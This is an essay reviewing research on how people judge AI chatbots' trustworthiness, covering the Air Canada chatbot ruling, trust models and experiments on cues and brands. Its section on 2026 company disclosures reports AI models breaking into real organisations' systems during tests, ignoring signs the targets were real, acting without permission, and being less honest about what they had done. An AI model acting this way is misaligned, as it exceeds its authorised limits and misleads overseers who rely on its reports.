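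Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no reduction after the trip. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for return flights, applied for the reduction within a week, and did not get it. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words".

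Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers records the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

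Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was "inherently more trustworthy" than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable. The legal test was whether a customer had good grounds for relying on the reply, and the airline's name on the page was enough. Researchers would still call this overreliance, because Moffatt accepted a wrong answer.

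Making companies pay for their chatbots' mistakes gives them a reason to correct those mistakes, which makes a company's name somewhat better evidence that its chatbot is reliable. The incentive was small in this case because the decision came fifteen months after the booking and the sum was trivial for an airline. Compensation is also a better remedy when a chatbot's mistake leads someone to buy an expensive ticket than when it leads someone to take a dangerous combination of medicines.

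Business Law Today notes that the ruling was not a court decision, but calls it a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. A legal comment also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling leaves a good deal open. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, which may not have been a language model. The airline also failed to produce the contract terms that it said protected it, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked. The case concerned a deployer and its own customer, so it doesn't settle what a provider owes someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about ibuprofen.

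In Knowles and Richards' terms, the airline's defence was extremely bad facework because it implied that nobody was accountable for the chatbot. But the ruling was the kind of visible sanction they hoped lawsuits would produce.

### Friends and services

In the talk *AI and Trust*, security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) argued that people will misunderstand what they are dealing with when they talk to a chatbot. Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which we place in friends because we know them and their intentions, from social trust, which we place in strangers and organisations because laws and technology make their behaviour predictable. A friend and the post office can both deliver a parcel across town, but only the post office can do it for millions of people who have never met.

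Schneier says we regularly confuse interpersonal trust with social trust because we use one word for both, and so we think of companies as friends when they are services. Companies profit from this mistake and encourage it with mascots and chatty social media accounts. Schneier expects AI to make the confusion much worse, because chatbots use natural language, which people associate with other people, and because a useful assistant needs to know a lot about its user's life.

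For Schneier, the deeper problem is that people assume a thing is the same on the inside as on the surface. This assumption works for humans and does little harm with a government office, which is as bureaucratic as it seems. But a chatbot seems like a person when it is actually a system that a company runs for profit. He worries that such systems will be "double agents". A user who asks for a hotel may get the one that pays the company a commission, and the friendly conversation will make this harder to notice.

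Schneier concludes that governments must make AI trustworthy through transparency and safety laws, large penalties, and duties of loyalty like those of doctors and lawyers. He thinks it is a mistake to regulate AI instead of the companies that control it. Knowles and Richards also want regulation, but they would have auditors judge individual AI systems.

According to the theory of facework, moving from trust in a person to trust in a system need not be a mistake. A patient can learn something about a hospital from a nurse's care if that care reflects the hospital's rules. This argument applies less well to chatbots, because the conversation includes no person whose care could reflect an institution's rules.

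Another reply is that Schneier's two kinds of trust are too few. The University of Sydney's *Time for Trust* uses the term "mediated trust" for a mixture of the two. Technology can help people trust each other, as a taxi app does for drivers and passengers. People also have to trust the technology itself, and their view of it depends on the institutions and spokespeople behind it. *Time for Trust* argues that AI will be held back if the public thinks of it as the work of "tech bros" out for private profit. Confusing a company with its public faces can therefore lower trust in its products as well as raise it.

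Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025) take the worry further than Schneier in *What’s It Like to Trust an LLM*, arguing that extensive use of language models could weaken people's ability to decide whom to trust, even in their personal relationships. They reason from a general model of trust, so this is a hypothesis about long-term effects.

### Machines, tools and companions

If Schneier is right, people who see a chatbot as a companion should trust it more and follow it more readily. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) report two relevant experiments in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, but one presented language models as machines, one as tools and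 one as companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

The companion video made language models seem more like minds. People who watched it gave the 40 capacities an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups, and rated the models as more human-like (2.62 against 2.15). But they didn't trust the models more. Trust in the models' outputs was highest after the tool video (4.77) and significantly lower after the companion video (4.31).

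Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the video study with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. Before answering each question, they read a response to it from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of the responses were right and, independently of that, half were inconsistent, meaning that they contradicted themselves. One inconsistent response said that it was possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there was completely banned.

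| | Participants' answers that agreed with Theta's |
|---|---|
| No video | 75.8% |
| Machine video | 75.1% |
| Tool video | 74.4% |
| Companion video | 76.6% |

The differences between these groups were not statistically significant. Whether Theta contradicted itself mattered far more. Participants agreed with 85% of consistent responses and 62% of inconsistent ones. The machine video widened this gap. Participants who had watched it agreed with 87% of consistent responses and 57% of inconsistent ones, so it had not simply made them suspicious of everything.

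Whether that counts as better judgement depends on what inconsistency indicates. In this experiment, half of the inconsistent responses gave the right answer, so people who rejected them rejected right answers as well as wrong ones. If real models contradict themselves mostly when they are wrong, the same vigilance would be more useful. Participants were poor at spotting errors directly. They agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance and may reflect mistaken beliefs they already held. Participants did not answer before seeing Theta's response, so some of those who agreed might have given the same answer anyway.

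The result counts against a simple version of Schneier's argument, in which thinking of a chatbot as a companion makes people believe what it tells them. It doesn't refute his main worry, because the study used a short video rather than months of daily conversation, and participants had nothing to lose over scuba diving. Schneier was also concerned with hidden commercial influence, and Theta had nothing to sell. Other experiments test the effects of a chatbot's own warmth, as opposed to a description of it as a companion.

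### Company disclosures in 2026

Knowles and Richards count AI companies among the institution's representatives, so a company's public conduct is also facework. It can be hard to decide which kind of facework it is, as two announcements from 2026 show.

On 30 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models should have had only simulated targets, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed a fourth case and corrected the July account, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic now wrote that the models had also behaved badly, discounting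 evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. Anthropic gave METR, an outside research organisation, access to records and staff for an independent investigation.

Admitting that a product did harm is positive facework under legitimation, and the opposite of what Knowles and Richards call brushing untrustworthy AI under the carpet. A company that publicly corrects its first account also gives readers some reason to believe the corrected one. Anthropic's disclosures are less flattering under domination, because it reported new monitoring that would catch such behaviour but also said that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this severe.

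Knowles and Richards want the institution to hold power, but here Anthropic searched its own records and decided what to publish. METR's access also depends on an agreement with Anthropic. A separate incident comes closer to what they want, because an outside body found the problem and made it public. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests.

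OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to act without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

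This looks like positive facework, since the company removed a bad system and showed that people were in control of it. Giving up a finished product is also expensive, and harder to fake than a page about safeguards, such as *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November. Still, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and announced the result. It also had other reasons to look careful. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. The decision may still have been right, but these motives make it weaker evidence of the company's principles.

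The theory doesn't clearly predict how such announcements affect trust. Knowles and Richards expect the public to be reassured when somebody finds and removes harmful AI. They also hold that when AI systems seem untrustworthy, people conclude that the institution has failed to regulate them. Anthropic's disclosure gave the public grounds for both reactions, so either a rise or a fall in trust would fit the theory.

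No study seems to have measured whether either announcement changed public trust, let alone reliance. Surveys taken before and after would be hard to interpret because both announcements came amid a run of similar incidents and announcements. An experiment could be more informative if some participants read about a disclosure and then all of them received a mixture of right and wrong answers from the same model. Reading about the disclosure would probably do little to improve their judgement, because the man with the bad back might conclude from OpenAI's decision that the company has some integrity, but he can't tell from it whether the model on his phone is right about ibuprofen.

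## How users turn cues into judgements of trustworthiness

OpenAI's announcement can affect the man's opinion of his chatbot only if he hears about it and thinks it bears on his question. Psychologists have modelled these steps between a fact about a system and a user's opinion of it. Their models help to explain how a cue can greatly raise trust without making that trust more accurate.

### Relevant, available, detected and used

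Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, point out that the standard theories explain how people come to trust something they already see as trustworthy, but not how they come to see it that way. Their Trustworthiness Assessment Model describes this earlier stage. Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues, and a cue supports an accurate inference only if it meets four conditions:

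- Relevance: the cue varies with the system's actual trustworthiness. A chatbot's error rate on drug interactions is relevant to the man's question. A friendly avatar isn't, because a company can add one to any model.
- Availability: the user can get at the cue. The provider may know the error rate but keep it to itself.
- Detection: the user notices the cue. An error rate on a page behind a faint link is available, but hardly anyone will see it.
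- Utilisation: the user interprets the cue correctly and gives it the right weight. Someone who reads that a chatbot gets 2% of questions wrong also needs to know whether the test questions were anything like his own.

Schlicker and colleagues took these conditions from psychologist David Funder's 1995 Realistic Accuracy Model, which describes how people judge each other's personalities. People can't see a new colleague's extraversion directly, so they infer it from cues such as how much she talks and the bright colours she wears. Some traits are easier to judge than others, according to a personality textbook from W. W. Norton. The same is probably true of AI systems. A user can tell within a week whether a chatbot writes good letters, but not what the company does with them afterwards.

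Trustworthiness in this model also depends on what the user needs. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 95% of melanomas on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both require 90%, the system is trustworthy only for the first. Similarly, a tool that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, but not for an expert who would do better.

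Second-hand cues, such as a colleague's recommendation or a company's decision to adopt a chatbot, save users a lot of work because somebody else has already assessed the system, but that person applied their own standards. A manager may call a chatbot trustworthy because it cut costs, and an employee may take this to mean that its answers are right. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues applied the model to medical agents built on language models and found that people's assessments varied with their standards, their naive theories and how they found and used cues.

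A user can interpret every available cue sensibly and still reach the wrong conclusion. For example, if a provider has published nothing about drug interactions and everything the user can find suggests a competent system, the user's good opinion of it is justified but may be inaccurate. Schlicker and colleagues warn against blaming users in this position, since the remedy is to make relevant cues available.

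### The lens equation

The model also draws on the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who compared cues to a lens through which people look at something they can't observe directly. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist in Manhattan who has to guess the heights of skyscrapers, perhaps by counting floors or comparing each building with its neighbours. A cue's validity is how closely it tracks the real heights, and its utilisation is how closely her guesses follow it. Researchers measure both as correlations, as in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

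Suppose that a user looks at 50 chatbots and rates how accurate she expects each to be on questions about medicines, and that pharmacists then measure how accurate they really are. The lens equation breaks down her success into parts:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²) × (1 − Rₛ²))

To calculate the parts, researchers fit two formulas to the same cues. One predicts the chatbots' actual accuracy and the other predicts her ratings.

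- rₐ is achievement, the correlation between her ratings and the chatbots' actual accuracy.
- Rₑ is predictability, or how well the cues predict actual accuracy when a formula gives them the best possible weights.
- Rₛ is consistency, or how well the cues predict her ratings. It is low if she gives different ratings to chatbots with the same cues.
- G is matching, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if she gives the cues the relative weights they deserve.
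- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if she has picked up on something real that the formulas miss, such as a telling combination of cues.

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) reports that C averaged only 0.08 in earlier research, so the last term is usually small. Achievement is then roughly the product of matching, predictability and consistency, and it is low if any of them is low.

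Expertise doesn't guarantee a high correlation between judgements and outcomes. In one study that Kaufmann and colleagues collected, three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their judgements had practically no correlation (−0.001) with how long the patients lived. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the slides contained too little information or the pathologists misread them, but the lens equation separates these two explanations.

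The equation simplifies when there is only one cue, because both formulas then depend on it. Their predictions correlate perfectly, so G is 1 (or −1 if the user reads the cue backwards). If C is 0, achievement is the cue's validity times its utilisation. The table applies this to two cues with invented values.

| Cue | Validity | Utilisation | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished design | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
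| Independent test results | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

The test results help the user more than the design does, although she gives them less than half as much attention. Her achievement would be only 0.1 even if her ratings followed the design perfectly, but it would be 0.42 if they followed the test results as closely as they now follow the design.

If she uses both cues, and the two are unrelated, her achievement is the sum of the products, 0.25. Swapping the weights, so that she follows the test results at 0.7 and the design at 0.3, raises it to 0.45. The increase comes entirely from G, which rises from 0.54 to 0.97, because the cues are as informative as before (Rₑ is 0.61) and she is as consistent (Rₛ is 0.76).

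Achievement does not measure a user's general level of trust. If a user adds two points to every rating, the correlation stays the same, even if she now overestimates every chatbot. In Lee and See's terms, the equation captures something like resolution but not calibration. The reassuring badge in the earlier example raised trust in all of an AI's answers, so it could increase overreliance without changing achievement.

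A cue's usefulness also depends on what the user is comparing. A company's logo might help her choose among 50 chatbots if some companies make better ones. But if she is judging 50 answers from one chatbot, the same logo appears above all of them, so it can't help her tell the right answers from the wrong ones. An overall error rate has the same limitation. Schlicker and colleagues note that a user whose system is wrong 5% of the time still has to decide whether the answer on the screen belongs to that 5%. Appropriate reliance depends on judging individual answers, which requires cues that vary from one answer to the next.

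People can learn which cues to rely on if they find out after each guess whether they were right. Scholten and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which participants in such tasks reached high achievement, although they applied what they had learnt inconsistently. Beginners tend to follow the most conspicuous cues until they learn which are valid. Chatbot users seldom find out whether their judgements about medicines were right, so they may never learn which cues are valid there.

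### When people take mental shortcuts

The lens equation can show that a user gives too much weight to design, but not why. Liao and Sundar offer an explanation in a model they call MATCH. MATCH starts with the attributes of the AI model that would justify trust, which they adapt from Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. Users see only what the system displays, which may be its answers, information about how it works, or the design and controls of the interface. Each display contains cues that can trigger heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that lead the user directly to a judgement.

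| Shortcut | What the user concludes | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An official body approved it, so it is good | The body is not independent, or approved something else |
| Popularity | Many people use it, so it must work | The other users can't spot errors either |
| Machine | Machines are more reliable than people | The machine is poor at this particular task |
| Explainability | It can explain its answer, so it is competent | The user hasn't assessed the explanation |
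| Confirmation | It agrees with me, so it is right | The user knows little about the subject |

Liao and Sundar draw on older theories of persuasion to explain when people use shortcuts. These theories distinguish systematic processing, in which people examine the content carefully, from heuristic processing, in which they rely on a cue and a rule of thumb. People are likely to use heuristic processing when they lack the motivation or the ability to examine the content, and ability includes time and attention as well as knowledge.

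A man with a bad back has plenty of motivation to check a chatbot's answer about medication, but he doesn't know any pharmacology, so he won't find a mistake in it however carefully he reads. A pharmacist at the end of a long shift could find the mistake but might be too tired to look. Telling users to think harder would help the pharmacist more than the man.

The same cue can therefore help one user and mislead another. Liao and Sundar imagine an app that suggests diagnoses to patients and their doctors. Jessie, a doctor, can compare the app's explanation with her own reasoning, so a bad explanation will lower her trust. Eric, a patient, can't assess the explanation and may trust the app more just because it gives one. If the app's designers tested explanations only on doctors, they would conclude that explanations improve judgement and miss the risk to patients.

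Everyone needs shortcuts, and using them isn't always a mistake. In the imaginary app, Eric can also see how his doctor rated earlier diagnoses, and it is sensible for him to trust the app because she does. Liao and Sundar consider a shortcut well founded if its conclusion is likely to be true in the circumstances. They also consider it well founded for Eric to trust a certificate from the company's own review board. This seems too generous, since the company chooses the board's members. Knowles and Richards expect certificates of this kind to erode trust.

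There is some evidence that people judge by appearances. In an older survey of 2,500 web users that Liao and Sundar cite, participants judging websites mentioned the look of the design more often than any other cue. But MATCH is a conceptual model, and Liao and Sundar estimated its cue ratings for Eric and Jessie themselves. An earlier model by Sundar lists 29 shortcuts, enough to explain almost any result afterwards. For example, giving percentages might make users trust a chatbot more because numbers impress them, or less because the percentages remind them that it makes mistakes. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to predict in advance which shortcut a cue will trigger, and in whom.

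### Warranted trust

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, propose a three-step test of whether trust is warranted, that is, caused by the system's trustworthiness:

1. Measure how much users trust the system.
2. Change how good the system really is, for instance by making it give worse answers.
3. Measure trust again.

Trust is more warranted when it changes with the system's quality. A pharmacy could test this, preferably without involving real patients, by secretly replacing the model behind its help window with a worse one and keeping the same logo, colours and tone. If users trusted the window as much as before, something other than the quality of the answers must have been sustaining their trust.

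Jacovi and colleagues add two requirements that many trust questionnaires don't meet. Researchers have to specify what people are trusting the system to do, since someone may trust a chatbot to get a recipe right but not to keep a secret. Users must also have something to lose. On this view, asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task doesn't measure trust.

Trust can be appropriate, meaning at the right level, without being warranted. If a user trusts an excellent chatbot because she likes its logo, her trust is appropriate only by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) draws the same distinction, though it treats warranted trust as usually appropriate.

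Jacovi and colleagues consider a case in which companies with large budgets build both better models and better interfaces. Interface quality would then correlate with model quality, so the interface would have some validity as a cue in Brunswik's terms, and a user who relied on it would do better than one who guessed. But trust based on the interface would still be unwarranted, because a change in the model alone would not affect that trust. The correlation would also disappear if companies with bad models started to buy good interfaces.

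Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic trust is based on the system's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user has to understand how the system actually reached its answer, and that process has to match the user's idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust is based on the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The record, or the test that produced it, has to be a good guide to how the system will perform in the cases the user cares about.

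The man with the bad back is unlikely to form intrinsic trust. He has no clear idea of how a pharmacist would reason about his tablets, and the reasoning a chatbot displays may not be what produced its answer. He has to rely on extrinsic grounds, usually what he has heard about experts' tests of the system. Jacovi and colleagues call this trust by proxy. He must then judge the experts instead of the system.

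Extrinsic grounds also make the three-step test harder to interpret. If a pharmacists' association tests chatbots every December, a model that gets worse in January may keep its good reputation until the next test. An experimenter who measured users' trust in February would call it unwarranted, even though trust does follow quality after a delay. This delay matters with chatbots because a provider can change the model overnight.

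### Cues that are expensive to fake

Most of what users can easily find out about a chatbot comes from the company that sells it, which wants to be trusted whether or not it deserves to be. To explain when such a company is believable, Liao and Sundar borrow the theory of costly signals from evolutionary psychology. A cue is credible if faking it would cost an untrustworthy provider more than it would gain by being believed, while an honest provider would still gain more than the cue costs.

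For example, suppose two companies each sell a medicines chatbot to 100,000 subscribers. Every year, the good chatbot gives seriously wrong advice to 1 subscriber in 1,000, and the bad one to 20 in 1,000. A company earns an extra £2 per subscriber, or £200,000, if its customers believe its chatbot is reliable. To persuade them, each company can either promise £200 to every subscriber who receives seriously wrong advice or spend £50,000 on an attractive web page about its commitment to safety.

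| | Good chatbot | Bad chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from being believed | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Cost of the guarantee | £20,000 | £400,000 |
| Profit or loss with the guarantee | +£180,000 | −£200,000 |
| Cost of the web page | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Profit with the web page | +£150,000 | +£150,000 |

Only the company with the good chatbot can profit from the guarantee, so customers have a reason to believe it. Both companies can profit from the web page, so customers can't use it to tell which chatbot is better, even though the good company would pay more for the page than for the guarantee.

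This shows a weakness in how MATCH applies the theory. Liao and Sundar recommend "expensive" cues, meaning any that a company must invest time, money or infrastructure in to make believable. Their examples include thorough documentation, certification and features that let users customise the system. But a customisation feature costs about the same to build for a bad model as for a good one. A cue is credible when it would cost more to provide for a bad model, so a high cost alone shows only that the company has money.

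Liao and Sundar worry that expensive cues could drive out small companies, but the example suggests that this depends on the cue. An honest company with 5,000 subscribers would gain £10,000 from being believed, so the web page wouldn't be worth its cost, but the guarantee would cost only £1,000.

The guarantee works only if customers notice the errors and can prove them. If they claim for only a quarter of the errors, the bad company pays £100,000 and still makes £100,000 by faking reliability. Jake Moffatt could show what Air Canada's chatbot had cost him, but people who react badly to a medicine may never suspect the chatbot's advice. A company could also collect subscriptions for a year and close before the claims arrived.

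Even a cue that is almost impossible to fake may have little effect on users. In formal verification, mathematicians or their software prove that a system will behave in a certain way for every possible input. A system that doesn't behave that way cannot have a valid proof, however much its maker spends. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited money and could let an adviser invest some of it. Participants read about either a human adviser or an automated one that came with no information about its quality, a certification, or a proof that it took customers' preferences into account.

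The proof had almost no effect on trust or any other outcome the researchers measured, although the median investment, made with imaginary money, was higher with the verified adviser. Learning afterwards whether the investment had succeeded changed trust substantially. The result of one investment is weak evidence, since good advisers sometimes lose money and bad ones sometimes make it. Tausch and colleagues' participants seem to have behaved much like the user in the lens example, neglecting the sounder cue and following the more vivid one. However, the proof covered only whether the adviser respected their preferences, and they may have cared more about whether it would make them money.

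### Judgement and habit

All these models describe someone who encounters a cue, interprets it and forms an opinion, but much everyday use doesn't involve these steps. Someone who has opened the same chatbot every morning for a year doesn't reassess its trustworthiness before asking what to cook. Schlicker and colleagues accept that people don't always look for cues deliberately and may not want to. They also suggest that regular users could get worse at noticing cues as they become used to a system, although experience could equally make them better.

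One reply is that trust, once formed, takes the form of habit. Ferrario and Loi (2022) treat trust as "anti-monitoring", linking trust in a system to not needing to keep checking it. On this view, users who no longer look at the warnings or open the links may be the ones who trust the chatbot most, and the models explain how that trust formed.

If a hundred good answers led to her habit, it may be a fair summary of her experience. But she will have been able to check most of those answers, and the habit can easily extend to answers about medicines, which she may not be able to check. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which laypeople's opinions of a system depended more on a few experiences of their own than on large-scale tests. A habit can also outlast the conditions that justified it. If the provider replaces the model with a worse one under the same name, she will probably carry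 on as before until something goes noticeably wrong.

The lens equation is little help here because it describes a user with one set of weights. Scholten and colleagues criticise it for missing how people change their use of cues over time, and it would also miss when someone stopped looking at them. Such changes affect how far experimental results generalise. Participants who see a label or warning for the first time, in a session where researchers have asked them to judge answers, are probably giving it more attention than they would in everyday use. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers would have to measure it again after the same people had used the system for a month.

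## Brand and provider identity

Providers often keep a product's name when they replace the model behind it, so the name is one of the steadier cues a user has. It is also usually one of the earliest. People have an opinion of Google before they use its chatbot, Gemini, and a pharmacy's customers may have had an opinion of it for years before it added a help window.

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Of those who had heard of Gemini but did not use it, 60% ranked it among the three platforms they trusted most. The equivalent figures were 54% for ChatGPT and 41% for Claude. Among each platform's users, the figures were 78% for ChatGPT and 76% for Claude, so the gap between users and non-users was wider for Claude, the less familiar of the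 two. Zou describes this as trust earned through use. But people who already trust Claude may be more likely to try it, and Zou accepts that a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

### Two names on one product

For trust in an organisation to extend to its software, a customer has to infer that the organisation has checked the software. For example, a customer might reason that because a pharmacy has always been careful with their prescriptions, it must have checked that a chatbot carrying its name is reliable. This conclusion follows only if the pharmacy knows how to check a language model, which is a different skill from dispensing medicine, and has enough control over the chatbot for its care to make a difference.

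The provider and the deployer share that control. The provider trains the model, which largely determines what information the model can draw on and how often it makes things up. The deployer picks the model, writes the instructions that accompany every question, and decides which warnings to show. Within the limits of its contract with the provider, it also decides what happens to the conversations. The pharmacy's name is therefore better evidence of how the man's data is handled and whom he can complain to than of whether the chatbot is right about ibuprofen. The provider's name would be more useful for judging the answer, but it may not appear on the page.

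An AI product often involves more than two companies. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people at 12 private organisations who built, sold, bought or used software based on language models. One firm might label the training data, another train a general model, and a third adapt that model and build an application that a bank then offers its staff. The chains involved more than five organisations and at least twenty people, so hardly anyone could form a well-informed opinion of every link.

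Twelve interviewees said they would trust AI technology only if they also trusted the organisations behind it. In other cases, trust in a company replaced any judgement of the product. A consultant at one supplier called this trust "a big part of our successful adoption rate". Some of it came from years of using a supplier's conventional software, which made customers willing to accept its language models too. A product manager at one such customer had doubts about this and thought "trust but verify" might be a better policy.

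Five product managers were reassured that another organisation used the same or a similar service. If that organisation had reasoned the same way, it may not have tested the service either. A manager at a supplier described a related problem, in which each company assumes a risk is "someone else's problem down the line" and nobody deals with it.

Some employees of AI suppliers were less trusting than the customers. Thirteen said they distrusted their employer because its AI services fell short ethically, but they stayed to keep their jobs.

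These interviews show that trust in a company can substitute for trust in its AI, but not how common this is. Balayn and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional contacts, and several of the researchers worked at ServiceNow, which sells AI software. Two suppliers employed 48 of the 71 interviewees, so much of the evidence about customers' trust comes from their suppliers' employees.

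### A university's chatbot and ChatGPT

At the end of 2024, a German university launched a chatbot with its own name, logo and colours. By default, it ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Microsoft hosted in a Swedish data centre. The university had not retrained the model. ChatGPT also ran on GPT-4o at the time, so students and staff could use much the same model under two names.

For *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 people between March and May 2025. Of these, 116 used both the campus and commercial systems at least once a month and rated each on five-point scales.

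| Average rating, 1 to 5 | University's chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Hallucinations noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Caution about hallucinations | 4.18 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last two were not. Users trusted the university's chatbot more and noticed fewer invented facts in its answers, but they found it no more useful and said they were about equally careful with both.

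Hannig and colleagues then asked both systems 50 questions that invite common misconceptions, using GPT-4o for each. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. The sample is too small to show that the university's chatbot was worse. If both systems were equally prone to error and their answers were independent, a gap of six or more would still occur about a quarter of the time. A second test measured how well each system recognised invented answers across 10,000 examples, and the university's chatbot did slightly better (72% against 70%). Neither test gives much reason to think that the university's chatbot really hallucinated less.

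Some of the extra trust may still have been justified, because the university did offer more privacy. It kept conversations out of model training and restricted access to its internal network. The trust questionnaire covered a system's purpose and integrity as well as its ability, so someone could reasonably give the university's chatbot a higher score without expecting better answers.

Privacy doesn't explain why users noticed fewer hallucinations in the university's chatbot than in ChatGPT. The logo may have made them less alert, or they may have missed the university's warning, which appeared only on the login page, while ChatGPT's appeared below its text box. They also used the university's chatbot mainly for study and work, but used ChatGPT for private purposes too, so they may have encountered different errors. Many knew little about the university's system. When asked to mark five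 statements about it as true or false, 22% got all five right and 15% got none. One false statement was that the system offered models the university had trained.

People who trusted the university more also trusted ChatGPT more, and the link was not significantly stronger for the university's own chatbot. It should have been stronger if trust in the university had passed to its chatbot. Hannig and colleagues suggest that some people may be more trusting in general.

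There was also no trust gap between people who used only one of the systems. The 70 who used only the university's chatbot gave it a trust score of 3.33, and the 217 who used only ChatGPT gave it 3.27. One possible reason is that the difference between the systems matters to people only when they compare them. Another is that people had chosen which systems to use, so the groups may have differed to begin with. The university-only group still reported fewer hallucinations (3.40 against 3.75).

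The study was not a randomised experiment. The researchers had hoped for 250 people who used both systems. All those who used both rated the university's chatbot before ChatGPT, which also had features that the university's chatbot lacked, such as web search. The results show that people can have quite different opinions of two products built on one model, but not how much of the difference came from the name.

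### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

Experiments can isolate the effect of a name by attaching different names to the same text. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg randomly assigned 1,502 American adults to read health advice from one of three supposed sources (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026). The first was a registered nurse called Nurse Dobson, who replied through an online patient portal. The second was an "AI nurse", described as a system custom-trained on medical data, and the third was ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system.

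Participants read about fictional patients. One wanted to know whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, and another whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort. The advice for each was either what most people would expect or counterintuitive but, according to the researchers, accurate. For instance, some participants read advice to treat the chest discomfort as acid reflux, because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

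| Source | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Should the patient take it? (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |

The human nurse had a clear advantage, but credibility did not differ significantly between ChatGPT and the "AI nurse", which had a medical job title and a claim of specialist training. People may have sensibly discounted the title, since a company can give one to any general-purpose model. Alternatively, they may have valued the specialist training but felt more comfortable with a product they had heard of, so that the two effects cancelled out.

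Whether the advice matched expectations mattered about as much as who gave it. Expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and counterintuitive advice scored 3.12. The gap was wider for advice about chest discomfort (0.48 points) than for advice about eggs (0.20). All the advice was meant to be accurate, so people rated good advice lower because it surprised them, and did so most where a mistake could be most serious. The drop in credibility was similar whether the source was a person or a machine.

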